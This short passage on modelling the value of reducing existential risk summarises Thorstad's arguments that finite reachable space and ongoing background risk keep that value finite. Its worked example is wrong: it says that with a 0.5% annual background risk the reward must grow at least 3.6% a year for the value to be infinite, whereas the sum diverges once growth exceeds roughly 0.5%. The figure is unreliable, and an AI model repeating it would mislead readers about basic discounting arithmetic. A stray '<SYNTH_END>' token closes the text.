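Thorstad notes that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space, which may rule out infinite value, and that the decision theory of infinite payoffs is unsettled. A continuing risk of catastrophe also helps keep the value finite. If a background risk of 0.5% a year persisted after success, the reward would have to grow by at least 3.6% a year for V to be infinite. A modeller who assumes both permanent safety and permanent growth should therefore check that V is finite before trusting the threshold.
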